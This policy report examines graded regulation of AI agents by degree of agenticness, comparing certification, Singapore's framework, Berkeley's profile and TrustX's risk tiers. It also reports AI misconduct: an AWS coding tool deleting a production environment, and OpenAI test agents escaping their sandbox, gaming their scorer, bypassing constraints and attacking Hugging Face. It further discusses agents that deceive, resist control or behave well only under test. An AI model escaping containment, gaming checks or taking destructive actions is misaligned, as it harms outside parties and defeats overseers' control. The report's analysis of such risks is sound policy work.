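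Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against each other. This is good evidence for keeping a human in charge of a decision with enormous stakes, but it is weaker evidence about agenticness, because the warning computers only reported apparent missiles. A simple rule that launched missiles whenever the count passed 100 could have started a war without planning or choosing a method. That rule would have been so dangerous because of its directness, one of Chan and colleagues' four dimensions.

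Less control may also make harm harder to correct. Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned about delayed harms, which appear long after their cause, and systemic harms, which become embedded in society. Both can result from decisions that look trivial individually. Their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Version C could cause similar harm by persuading 400 small suppliers to wait 75 days for payment instead of 30. A clerk reading its messages one by one would see nothing wrong, but some suppliers might run out of cash.

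Long-term planning can make such harms more likely. Some social media companies train their recommendation systems to maximise long-run measures such as user engagement. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that these systems have an incentive to change users' preferences to raise the measure. But they say that many of the harms people blame on social media involve no algorithm trained to act over long periods, and that the evidence for many of these harms is mixed.

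The link between control and harm therefore depends on whether a person checking each action as it happened would have caught the problem. A clerk can catch a wrong amount on an invoice, but approving each message would do little about a gradual change that affects hundreds of suppliers.

### Two incidents

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, had a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarised. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

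Amazon blames the interruption on access controls that a user misconfigured, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual changes. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

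Both accounts may be partly right. The access controls explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and underspecification explains why it could choose deletion as its method. Directness mattered too, since a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the tool resolve the problem without human intervention. Nothing in either account suggests that a long planning horizon played a part. Amazon has since required peer review before developers, whether or not they use AI, can access the production systems that customers use.

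The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to attribute to a missing approval step. OpenAI was testing agents that were meant to have no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The attackers reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face took three days to detect the intrusion and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Newsbeast's Greek-language report *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*.

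Nearly every dimension of agency was high in this case. The agents were pursuing a goal, since several of their joint projects aimed to trick the software that scored their test. They chose their own methods and coordinated their work over multiple days. A consultant at the security firm Huntress told reporters that about 200 impossible tasks had set off the incident, because the agents bypassed their constraints instead of failing the tasks.

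Directness is the exception. It would have scored low beforehand, because OpenAI designed the test to seal the agents off from the outside world. The agents then used their other abilities to get out, so their directness rose without anyone deciding that it should. This is the best evidence that agenticness can cause harm by itself, and not only when somebody has forgotten to supervise.

Supervision was also missing. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, the agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone noticed. OpenAI has promised closer monitoring and a faster response to security alerts. But the agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, so a person could hardly have approved each step.

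Neither case shows how often agentic systems cause harm, because people heard about both only after something had gone wrong. American companies also do not have to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress who wants mandatory reporting, told reporters that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but, because of this, could not be sure.

### High stakes without agency, and agency without stakes

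A credit-scoring formula can determine whether a family gets a mortgage, even though it would rate close to zero on most measures of agenticness. It turns someone's borrowing record into a number, and it makes no plans, chooses no methods and takes no action.

Diagnostic software can be similar if doctors usually follow it. Suppose a program misreads one scan in 100, and the doctors reviewing its results catch half of the mistakes. Across 100,000 patients, 500 would receive a wrong diagnosis, even though the system never acts without a human. Chan and colleagues accept that automated decisions in fields such as health care and the courts can cause diffuse, long-term harms much like those they expect from agentic systems.

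By contrast, AlphaGo and chess engines would score high on several dimensions of agenticness without putting anyone at risk. If duties depended on agenticness alone, AlphaGo's owner might have to keep logs and report incidents, while the lender that relied on credit scores might not.

AlphaGo is also more securely harmless than the OpenAI test agents were before they escaped, because it can only produce moves in a board game. The agents could run code, and only OpenAI's security measures kept them from reaching other people's computers.

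A supporter of the original argument can reply that these examples compare systems with different stakes, and that agenticness matters when the stakes are equal. The invoice assistant supports this reply. Suppose the model gets 1% of invoices wrong and a clerk catches nine in ten of those errors. On a hundred €400 invoices a day, version A, which has the clerk, loses €40 a day on average, while version B, which pays without a check, loses €400.

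Now suppose version A drafts the payment for a single invoice of €2 million. With the same error rate and the same clerk, the expected loss is €2,000, five times what version B loses in a day. The less agentic version is more dangerous here because it handles more money.

The example of the doctors also shows that greater expected harm does not always justify more oversight, because oversight is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of the harm. A second clerk might catch most of the remaining errors on the €2 million invoice, but a second doctor who also defers to the software would prevent few of the 500 wrong diagnoses. Anthropic similarly warns that a rule requiring human approval of every action an agent takes would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

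### How risk and autonomy combine in practice

Anthropic's study is one of the few attempts to measure risk and autonomy together. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build software on Anthropic's models. They had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. They then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores. The table shows some of the groups with the highest average risk or autonomy.

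| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that leak access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
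| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Retrieving medical records has less than half the autonomy score of trading cryptocurrency but twice the risk score. Across the whole sample, most actions carried little risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Anthropic describes the area of the chart where both are high as "sparsely populated but not empty". About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible.

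The figures show that highly autonomous agents can do low-risk work, but not that autonomy is safe, because people decide where to allow it. If a hospital lets an agent manage its meeting rooms but not its prescriptions, its data will link high autonomy with low risk, but won't show what would happen if the agent prescribed drugs.

The scores have other weaknesses. Anthropic considers them useful for comparing actions but not precise. Its researchers could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe many of the riskiest groups, including some of the apparent data theft, were security tests. They rated each call separately and could not reliably link calls from the same agent, so the study would miss harms that build up over many small actions, like the one to version C's suppliers. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The data come from late 2025 and early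 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic expects actions at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common.

### Cause, multiplier or stand-in

On the evidence above, agenticness usually multiplies the stakes. Removing the clerk made the loss on small invoices ten times as large, but a game of Go or a meeting reminder has almost no stakes to multiply. If this is right, the trigger for obligations should depend on both agenticness and stakes. It should also be able to cover systems with very little agenticness, because a credit score can do serious damage even when the system that produces it is barely agentic.

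Agenticness may sometimes be only a proxy for missing supervision, and the AWS incident mostly fits that description. A legislature that accepted this explanation could leave goal-directedness and planning out of its test and ask whether someone who understands an action can stop it in time. That test would also detect the lack of supervision when the doctor approves diagnoses without looking at the scans, which a test of human involvement alone would miss.

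The Hugging Face attack does not fit either explanation well. Its agents were persistent, free to choose their methods and able to run code, and this combination let them get past the measures meant to contain them. If agenticness can cause harm in this way, duties should begin before a company decides what to use a system for, and they should cover internal tests as well as released products. One incident is not enough to justify such duties for every agent, and version C, whose tools only send messages and payments, could not do the same thing. The case for using agenticness alone as the trigger is strongest for systems that might be able to escape their own limits.

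## What duties would attach to each degree?

Most of the scales described so far assign a level without attaching duties to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, for example, largely leave open what a company should do differently at autonomy level A.4 than at A.3. A few proposals do attach duties to degrees. None is law, but a legislature that wanted a graded scheme would probably start from them. They differ on who should set a system's level and what should follow from it.

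### Who sets the level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, and their examples include the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests and grants the certificate if the agent stays within the claimed level. Otherwise, the developer has to change the agent or the case. Other developers and other agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

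Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. A developer that changes any of these must apply again, though minor changes could go through faster. If the firm gave version B of the invoice assistant a tool for editing supplier records, the firm would need a new certificate, because B would face new situations in which it ought to ask for approval.

Customers' changes are harder to handle. A buyer who removes B's €500 limit has an L5 agent with an L4 certificate. Feng and colleagues do not explain how the issuer would find out.

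The other proposals leave the assessment to the company. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), each organisation that deploys an agent judges the risk and chooses the safeguards. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

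Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. The profile is voluntary, as is the framework it extends, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The trade publication PPC Land often uses words such as "mandates" and "requires" in its summary, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), but a university research centre cannot impose duties on anyone. The profile could gain force through contracts, because it advises companies that buy agents to write safeguards into their purchase agreements and to make sellers disclose autonomy levels.

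The remaining scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, is an online tool that companies can use to assess agents they have built. Self-assessment costs little and can happen before launch, but the firm filling in the form determines its agent's level and therefore its own duties.

### What changes from one level to the next

Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent's level should affect what an assessor tests. For agents at L4 and L5, assessors might examine the parts that handle long-term planning more rigorously. For agents at L2 and L3, developers might focus on the parts that decide when to ask the user for help.

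They also warn against reading too much into the gap between neighbouring levels. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent fails the same test because it has to wait for approval. A safety framework might rate the L4 agent as safer, but the two pose similar risks if the L4 agent's user can approve with one click.

The Berkeley profile uses six levels, from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. PPC Land describes its approach as scaling governance with the degree of agency instead of treating autonomy as binary. In practice, the main increase in duties comes between L3 and L4. Systems at L4 and L5 need an emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role.

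Many of the profile's other measures do not seem to depend on the level. Under these measures, organisations should report serious incidents to oversight bodies and add them to public databases. They should also require human approval for any external-facing communication, as a safeguard against misinformation. The approval requirement would affect version C more than anything on the L5 list, because a clerk would have to approve every message to a supplier. If the firm followed both the L5 list and the approval requirement, C would no longer be an L5 system.

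Madkour and her co-authors acknowledge that comprehensive logs can amount to continuous surveillance, so they advise companies to record only what safety, security and accountability require, and to delete it after a fixed period. *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on how institutions could govern societies of agents, calls the profile the most comprehensive risk taxonomy available for agentic AI, but criticises it for inheriting from NIST a focus on the single organisation. If version C negotiates with a supplier's agent, each company can manage its own software, but nobody is responsible for the exchange between them. Under the profile, organisations should test how agents behave together, but that is difficult when another company owns one of them.

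IMDA does not assign duties by level. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to act. The factors it lists as affecting the severity of harm include the field of use, access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. It lists autonomy only as a factor in the likelihood of harm, along with the complexity of the task and of the system. This fits the view that agenticness multiplies stakes that come from other sources, though IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors.

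IMDA's advice on human approval depends mainly on the action. It suggests approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever users have set their own limits. It also wants organisations to check that approvers actually review an agent's proposals, for example by tracking how often they reject or change them and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that people are approving without looking.

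Some companies have turned this advice into tiers. Dayos, which sells business automation software, uses an agent to handle IT support requests from its own staff. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall in the lowest tier. The agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
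- Another 30% are in the middle tier, including failed connections between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are closed to the agent.

Dayos assesses the stakes first and then decides how much autonomy an agent may have. The pharmaceutical company MSD takes the more familiar approach of starting with the agent's degree of agency. It sorts its agents into five levels, based on factors such as their permissions and the amount of human oversight. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those at middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's technical architects and may need testing. MSD will not enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run.

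A regulator could adopt either method. MSD's method suits a duty on the seller, who knows how the product works before anyone buys it, while Dayos's suits a duty on the deployer, who knows which tasks the agent will do. Dayos's method would also cover a barely agentic system whose mistakes are serious.

### Scoring by the worst dimension

Of these schemes, only ARC has a complete formula. The user starts with a checklist of six properties of agency, such as having a goal and being able to affect the environment. The answers show how agentic the system is but don't affect its tier. The user then picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and scores the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

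A system scores 1 on Autonomy if a human must take part in every action, 2 if it acts but a human can intervene, and 3 if nobody oversees it in real time. On Action Authority, it scores 1 if it only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it has "full transaction execution authority". Other dimensions cover how sensitive the data is, how many systems the agent can reach, how much it remembers, and whether people can undo what it does.

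A system is in Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 (medium risk) if its highest score is 2 and Tier 1 (low risk) if every dimension scores 1. The formula also compares the average score with a threshold of 1.5, but this never changes the tier. The average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or higher, which already rules out Tier 1.

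A system with one 3 and eleven 1s, a total of 14, therefore ends up in a higher tier than a system that scores 2 on everything, a total of 24. The designers intended this because they believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their example of a tool that advises people on clinical or financial decisions averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

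The drawback is that the lowest tier, Tier 1, is nearly empty. The designers score seven typical kinds of system and put none of them in it. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and can see a company's source code. The designers anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive and could discourage useful products, such as the software British hospitals introduced to listen to consultations, which had high-risk features but has made clinical work more efficient. They reply that warning developers early helps them build safeguards that make a product last. That is plausible for Tier 3, but a scheme that puts a code-completion tool in the same tier as software that makes purchases loses much of the advantage of grading.

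The example controls for Tier 1 systems are documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds validation by an outside body, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the company's board may have to approve the system before anyone uses it. Since ARC is voluntary, the duty to report means little unless a separate law provides a regulator that asks for the reports.

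### The invoice assistant under two schemes

Singapore's framework would place the three versions at different levels of human involvement. Version A fits the first level, where the agent proposes and a human operates, because a clerk reviews and sends every payment. B fits the third, where a human approves only critical steps, such as IMDA's example of a payment above a set amount. C fits the last, where the agent needs no approval and people may audit its work afterwards.

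ARC groups the systems differently. A scores 2 on Action Authority because it creates drafts, and 2 on Data Sensitivity if the invoices are confidential. It doesn't score 3 on anything, so it is in Tier 2. B executes payments, so it scores 3 on Action Authority and is in Tier 3. C is also in Tier 3, for the same reason and several others.

| Version | Singapore: human involvement | Singapore: main measures | TrustX: tier | TrustX: example controls |
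|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent proposes, human operates | Clerk approves each payment; company checks that the clerk really reviews them | 2, medium | Limits on behaviour, kill switch, closer monitoring |
| B | Agent operates, human approves | Clerk approves payments above €500; company monitors the rest and sets alerts for unusual ones | 3, high | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |
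| C | Agent operates, human observes | Audits after the event; approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, which would lower its level | 3, high | Same as B |

Singapore's framework also recommends logging and testing before launch for all three versions, with more attention to high-risk activities such as financial transactions. Neither scheme requires registration with a public authority.

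The boundary that matters most to the firm differs between the schemes. Under ARC it lies between A and B, because automatic payment brings in an outside assessor and perhaps the board. Lowering B's limit from €500 to €50 might not help, because the Action Authority scale has no score for small transactions. The firm could argue that a capped agent lacks "full" authority and should score 2, but B would still need low scores elsewhere, and paying through an outside bank probably counts as a 3 for System Reach.

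ARC's own example supports a more lenient reading. It describes transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but gives a typical one an Action Authority score of 1, as if it could only read or advise, and puts it in Tier 2. By the scale's wording, that agent should score 3. The firm's lawyers could cite this example to justify the lower score for B, which would give B the same duties as A.

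Singapore's advice is unclear about B as well. In one place IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. In another it lists making payments, of any size, among the irreversible actions for which a company might require approval. The firm could cite the first passage to justify paying a €400 invoice automatically, and a critic could cite the second to object.

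A case study in the same framework suggests a better duty for B than either approval or outside validation. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that caps the total transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the credential's terms. With a cap of €5,000 a day, B would stop after twelve invoices of €400 and could not pay out €40,000 unchecked. The cap limits how much is at stake without making B any less agentic, and the clerk would not have to approve more invoices unless the day's total reached the limit.

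### Banning the most capable planners

The heaviest duty a scheme can attach to a level is not to build the system at all. Mitchell and colleagues want that for fully autonomous agents. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose it for a different dimension, long-term planning, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*. They are concerned with "long-term planning agents", algorithms that produce plans and prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

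Cohen and colleagues begin with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a reward. If a very capable system plans far ahead to collect as much reward as possible, and people can withhold that reward, the system could do better by taking control of the reward away from them, if it had the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive to deceive people and resist their control, however developers train them.

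"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" questions whether testing, the usual response to a suspected danger, can work for highly capable long-term planning agents. A test that gives such an agent no real opportunity to escape control reveals little about what it would do with one, while a test that does give it the opportunity may cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The paper therefore concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

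Without the capability condition, the ban would cover a chess engine. It would also cover version C if its model chose today's message with next year's payment terms in mind. With the condition, C is almost certainly legal, since haggling over invoices is a long way from planning far better than humans do. But the condition also makes the proposal a yes-or-no label applied at the high end of a scale, so someone has to decide how capable is too capable and how long a horizon counts as long.

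The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face revealed a dangerous tendency, which suggests that testing can still find such problems. But it also harmed an outside company, which is close to what Cohen and colleagues fear. Their argument gets some further support from the Berkeley profile, which, according to PPC Land, notes that models have shown they can recognise when someone is testing them. An agent that behaves well only during tests would pass the private evaluations that Feng and colleagues want certificate issuers to run.

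That is a reason for caution about certificates for very capable planners, but a weak reason for withholding them from an invoice assistant. If C behaved worse with real suppliers than in a test, the firm could find out from the payment records and messages and switch C off. A ban makes sense only where people might not be able to discover the problem and shut the system down.

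## Does grading remove the bad incentives?

Tiers have boundaries too, like the one between versions A and B under TrustX's scheme, so a developer can still gain by staying just below a boundary. How much grading helps depends on how much the obligations change at each boundary and how easily a developer can alter the score.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) calls the relationship between a legal input and its output smooth when gradual changes in the input cause gradual changes in the output, as with a dimmer switch. The relationship is bumpy when a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. Some American states, for example, add to the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, and in Arkansas the addition can be ten years. Dealers at 100 and 900 feet face the same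 addition, while a dealer at 1,001 feet faces none.

Kolber points out that a law can be smooth or bumpy whether it is precise, like a ban on driving above sixty miles per hour, or vague, like a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, and a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. A sharper definition of "agent" would therefore make it easier to tell which systems are covered, but the obligations would still jump by the same amount at the threshold.

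*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty about a legal standard breaks up the bunching that a known standard would cause, because people can't stop just short of a line if they don't know where it is. But the paper also finds that uncertainty worsens incentives for people with mid-range costs, while improving them for people with costs at either extreme. A vague line would also remove the advance certainty that makes a binary label attractive.

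The best argument for smooth laws is that a small error in the input produces only a small error in the output, as Kolber (2021) explains in *Line Drawing in the Dark*. Suppose two assessors score the same product's agenticness at 0.48 and 0.52. If duties costing €200,000 began at 0.5, the first score would cost the developer nothing and the second €200,000. If the duties instead cost €40,000 for each 0.1 of agenticness, the two costs would differ by €16,000.

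American accident law has moved in this direction. Many states used to deny all compensation to injured people whose own carelessness contributed even slightly to the harm. Most now let them recover the share of the loss that the other party caused, though some still deny compensation once the injured person's fault reaches a certain level.

Kolber also argues that nobody can place a line sensibly without knowing what follows from it. He imagines a person who must mark where "tall" begins in a row of a hundred women ordered by height, without knowing whether the purpose is reaching a shelf or playing professional basketball. An assessor who must decide whether version B is "level 4" without knowing what level 4 requires has the same problem. Decisions are also hard to reuse in other legal systems. A finding that a system is agentic under California's SB 1106 might only put it on a state inventory,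 so it would be a poor reason for another government to demand outside testing.

### Four small steps instead of one

In the earlier example, each 0.1 of agenticness was worth €100,000, and a single line at 0.5 led developers to cut back every product between 0.5 and 0.7. Now suppose the law divides the €200,000 cost into four steps of €50,000, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a developer pays for every step below the product's score. Cutting a product back to the step just below its score saves €50,000, which is worthwhile if the score is less than 0.05 above that step. Developers therefore cut back products between 0.2 and 0.25, 0.4 and 0.45, 0.6 and 0.65, and 0.8 and 0.85.

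Those four ranges add up to 0.2 of the scale. If products are spread evenly, as many developers cut back as before, but the average cut falls from 0.1 to 0.025. More generally, if the duties cost C in total, a full point of agenticness is worth V, and the law has n equal steps, each range is C/(nV) wide and the average cut is C/(2nV). As long as the ranges do not overlap, they cover C/V in total for any number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the average cut but does not change how many developers cut back.

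A smooth charge has no threshold for developers to stay just below. If duties cost €40,000 per 0.1 of agency, a developer that gains €100,000 from each extra 0.1 has no reason to reduce its product's agency. The table shows the effect on 1,000 products spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Single line at 0.5 | Four steps | Smooth charge of €40,000 per 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products cut back | 200 | 200 | 0 |
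| Average cut | 0.1 | 0.025 | None |
| Value lost through cuts | €20 million | €5 million | None |
| Products with some duties | 300 | 750 | Practically all |
| Spending on compliance | €60 million | €90 million | €200 million |

Grading weakens the bad incentives but raises compliance spending. With four steps instead of a single line, 450 more products have duties, and developers spend €30 million more on compliance. A regulator that wants logs from moderately agentic software may think this is worth the money, because the single line gave it no logs from products below 0.7. The smooth charge is expensive partly because it is steep, reaching €400,000 for a product at 1. A charge of €20,000 per 0.1, which reaches €200,000 at 1, would cost €100 million in total.

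These results assume that every 0.1 of agenticness is worth €100,000. For a small developer who earns only €20,000 from each 0.1, grading makes the incentive worse. Under the single line, that developer cuts a product from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the four steps, each cut of 0.2 costs €40,000 and saves €50,000, so the developer goes down to 0.2. Under the smooth charge, every 0.1 costs more than it earns, so the developer removes as much agenticness as possible. A graded scheme with fixed costs could therefore leave the more agentic products to large companies.

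Grading also does not stop developers from splitting a product into parts that each score low. In the earlier example, splitting cost €30,000 and was the best choice for every product above 0.53. With four steps, splitting is the best choice above 0.23, because €30,000 is less than the first €50,000 of duties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* offers a partial safeguard by giving a system made of several agents the highest tier of any of them. That would not catch version B if the firm sold the invoice reader and the payment script separately, since neither part would score as high as the whole.

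### Which duties can vary smoothly

A charge in euros can rise by any amount, but most of the duties in this report are actions a company must take, and a law can adjust the amount required for only some of them.

| Duty | What a law could vary | Where a jump remains |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sampling | The share of actions that someone reviews afterwards | Finding the first reviewer |
| Log retention | The number of days a company keeps its records | Building the logging system |
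| Insurance | The amount of cover | An insurer may refuse the riskiest products |
| Registration | Nothing, since a product is either on the register or not | The whole duty |
| A ban | Nothing, since a product is either legal or not | The whole duty |

A smooth duty could take the form of audit sampling. A law might require a firm to review a share of its product's payments equal to a tenth of the product's score. A product at 0.3 that makes 100 payments a day would need three reviews a day, and one at 0.9 would need nine. This duty would also burden small developers less than a fixed cost would, since a firm whose software makes ten payments a day would review fewer than one a day.

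Human approval can also vary if the law sets an amount above which a person must approve, as version B's €500 limit does. Testing is harder to adjust. An assessor can spend five days or fifty on a product, but even the shortest test requires the firm to prepare a working copy and explain the system.

Even duties that increase gradually tend to start with a jump. Kolber notes that the difference between no nights in prison and one is much greater than the difference between 999 and 1,000. Similarly, a firm that has never kept logs must build a system to record them, but storing them for another month then costs very little. If developers behave like the South African taxpayers, they may cluster just below the lowest score that triggers any duty.

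The other drawbacks of smoothing that Kolber lists correspond to the practical advantages of a binary label: easier decisions, clearer notice and less room for bias. He thinks smooth laws can still guide people better overall if they produce more accurate results, but he does not always prefer them. For example, American police can generally arrest someone for a felony without a warrant, and he accepts that the sharp line between felonies and lesser crimes suits officers who must decide quickly.

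A formula can be easy to understand. A forum post called *brackets are a bad way to regulate* proposes setting minimum sentences for drug trafficking by formula and publishing sample results, from 5.2 years for one kilogram to 10 years for five. Anyone could check the answer with an online calculator. But the formula works because the police can weigh the drugs, and there is no comparable way to measure an invoice assistant's agency.

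Tax law has the same difficulty. Sharp lines dominate it, especially for classifications that depend on something other than income, according to the abstract of *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020), which Caron (2019) reproduced in *Fox & Goldin*. Agenticness is also a classification that depends on something other than income.

### What happened to the weight of Japanese cars

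Smoothing the steps does not help if developers distort the property that the law grades. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) studied a Japanese fuel-economy rule that set lower targets for heavier cars, with the target falling in steps as weight rose. A manufacturer whose car was slightly below a weight boundary could make it heavier and face an easier target.

Ito and Sallee counted cars at each weight and found a surplus at the regulatory boundaries. They estimated that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the policy's purpose, and are more dangerous to people outside them. A rough calculation based on extra deaths put the loss at about $1 billion a year. The later journal version, Ito and Sallee (2018), also reports that weight rose in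 response to the rules.

Their theory explains why removing the steps would not remove the problem. A rule that depends on weight acts like an implicit tax or subsidy on weight, which is larger when the target changes more steeply with weight. A smooth schedule would spread the distortion across all cars, while steps concentrate it near the boundaries. The distortion is also larger when manufacturers can change the attribute more easily, so it could be worse for software, which is easy to change.

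A developer could do this with Version C. If a scheme measured planning horizon by counting linked steps in a session, the firm could end C's session every ten steps and start the next with a written summary of the last. C would still negotiate with suppliers for weeks, but its score would drop. If the scheme measured directness by whether a clerk approves each message, the firm could add a button that approves 200 messages at once. Both changes would lower the score without giving anyone more control, and the first would make C's record harder to follow.

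The comparison with cars has limits. Ito and Sallee mainly analyse rules in which the attribute is not what the regulator wants to change, but they note that an attribute may belong in the rule if the regulator cannot target the harm directly and the attribute is correlated with it. Agenticness is closer to that case, because it often multiplies the stakes. Nobody benefited from the extra 110 kilograms, but the public may gain if a graded scheme leads the firm to make C less agentic by giving a clerk real control over its messages.

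Grading can still be better than a flat rule even if it distorts behavior. Under a flat American fuel-economy standard, a large car such as the Honda Accord would need a much bigger improvement than a smaller Volkswagen Jetta, and a graded standard narrows that gap. Ito and Sallee simulated both kinds of rule for Japan and found that grading by weight was more efficient than a flat standard, even after counting the distortion. The flat standard was better only when carmakers could trade compliance with one another. Trading suits fuel economy better than AI agents, because one firm's careful logs don't help the customers of a firm that keeps none.

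### Combining several dimensions

A scheme that grades several dimensions but assigns each product a single tier has to combine the scores, and the method it uses can change which product counts as more agentic.

Two example systems are scored on Chan and colleagues' dimensions, in the order underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and long-term planning. A supervised negotiator, which works like version C except that a clerk approves everything it sends, scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9). An all-rounder, which is moderately agentic in every respect, scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The table also includes version B, which acts directly but is otherwise barely agentic, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1).

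| System | Mean | Product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised negotiator | 0.70 | 0.073 | 0.9 |
| All-rounder | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.6 |
| Version B | 0.30 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

The negotiator ranks above the all-rounder by the mean but below it by the product. Taking the mean assumes that each dimension adds to the total separately, so strong planning can make up for a lack of direct action. Multiplying assumes that the dimensions depend on each other, so a system that can hardly act without a human is hardly agentic, however well it plans. That seems right for the negotiator if the clerk reads the messages properly, but wrong for version B, whose product is close to zero although nobody checks its small payments. Using the highest score, as TrustX in effect does, gives B a high score but cannot distinguish it from the supervised negotiator.

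The methods also create incentives for different kinds of avoidance. Under the mean, a developer can lower the overall score by 0.1 by taking 0.4 off whichever dimension is easiest to reduce. The incentive is stronger under the product. If the all-rounder's developer halves one dimension, the product falls by half, while the mean falls only from 0.60 to 0.525. Under the highest score, avoidance is harder because the negotiator's developer would have to lower three dimensions before anything changed. But the firm could also raise B's other three scores to 0.9, turning it into C, without taking on any new duty.

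### Why levels cannot simply be averaged

Decimal scores such as 0.6 imply that the distance from 0.5 to 0.6 is the same as the distance from 0.8 to 0.9. Most published schemes only rank systems by level and don't define how far apart the levels are. Level 4 autonomy is more than level 2, but the definitions don't make it twice as much. Averaging treats the gaps as equal, so the result depends on an assumption that isn't based on evidence.

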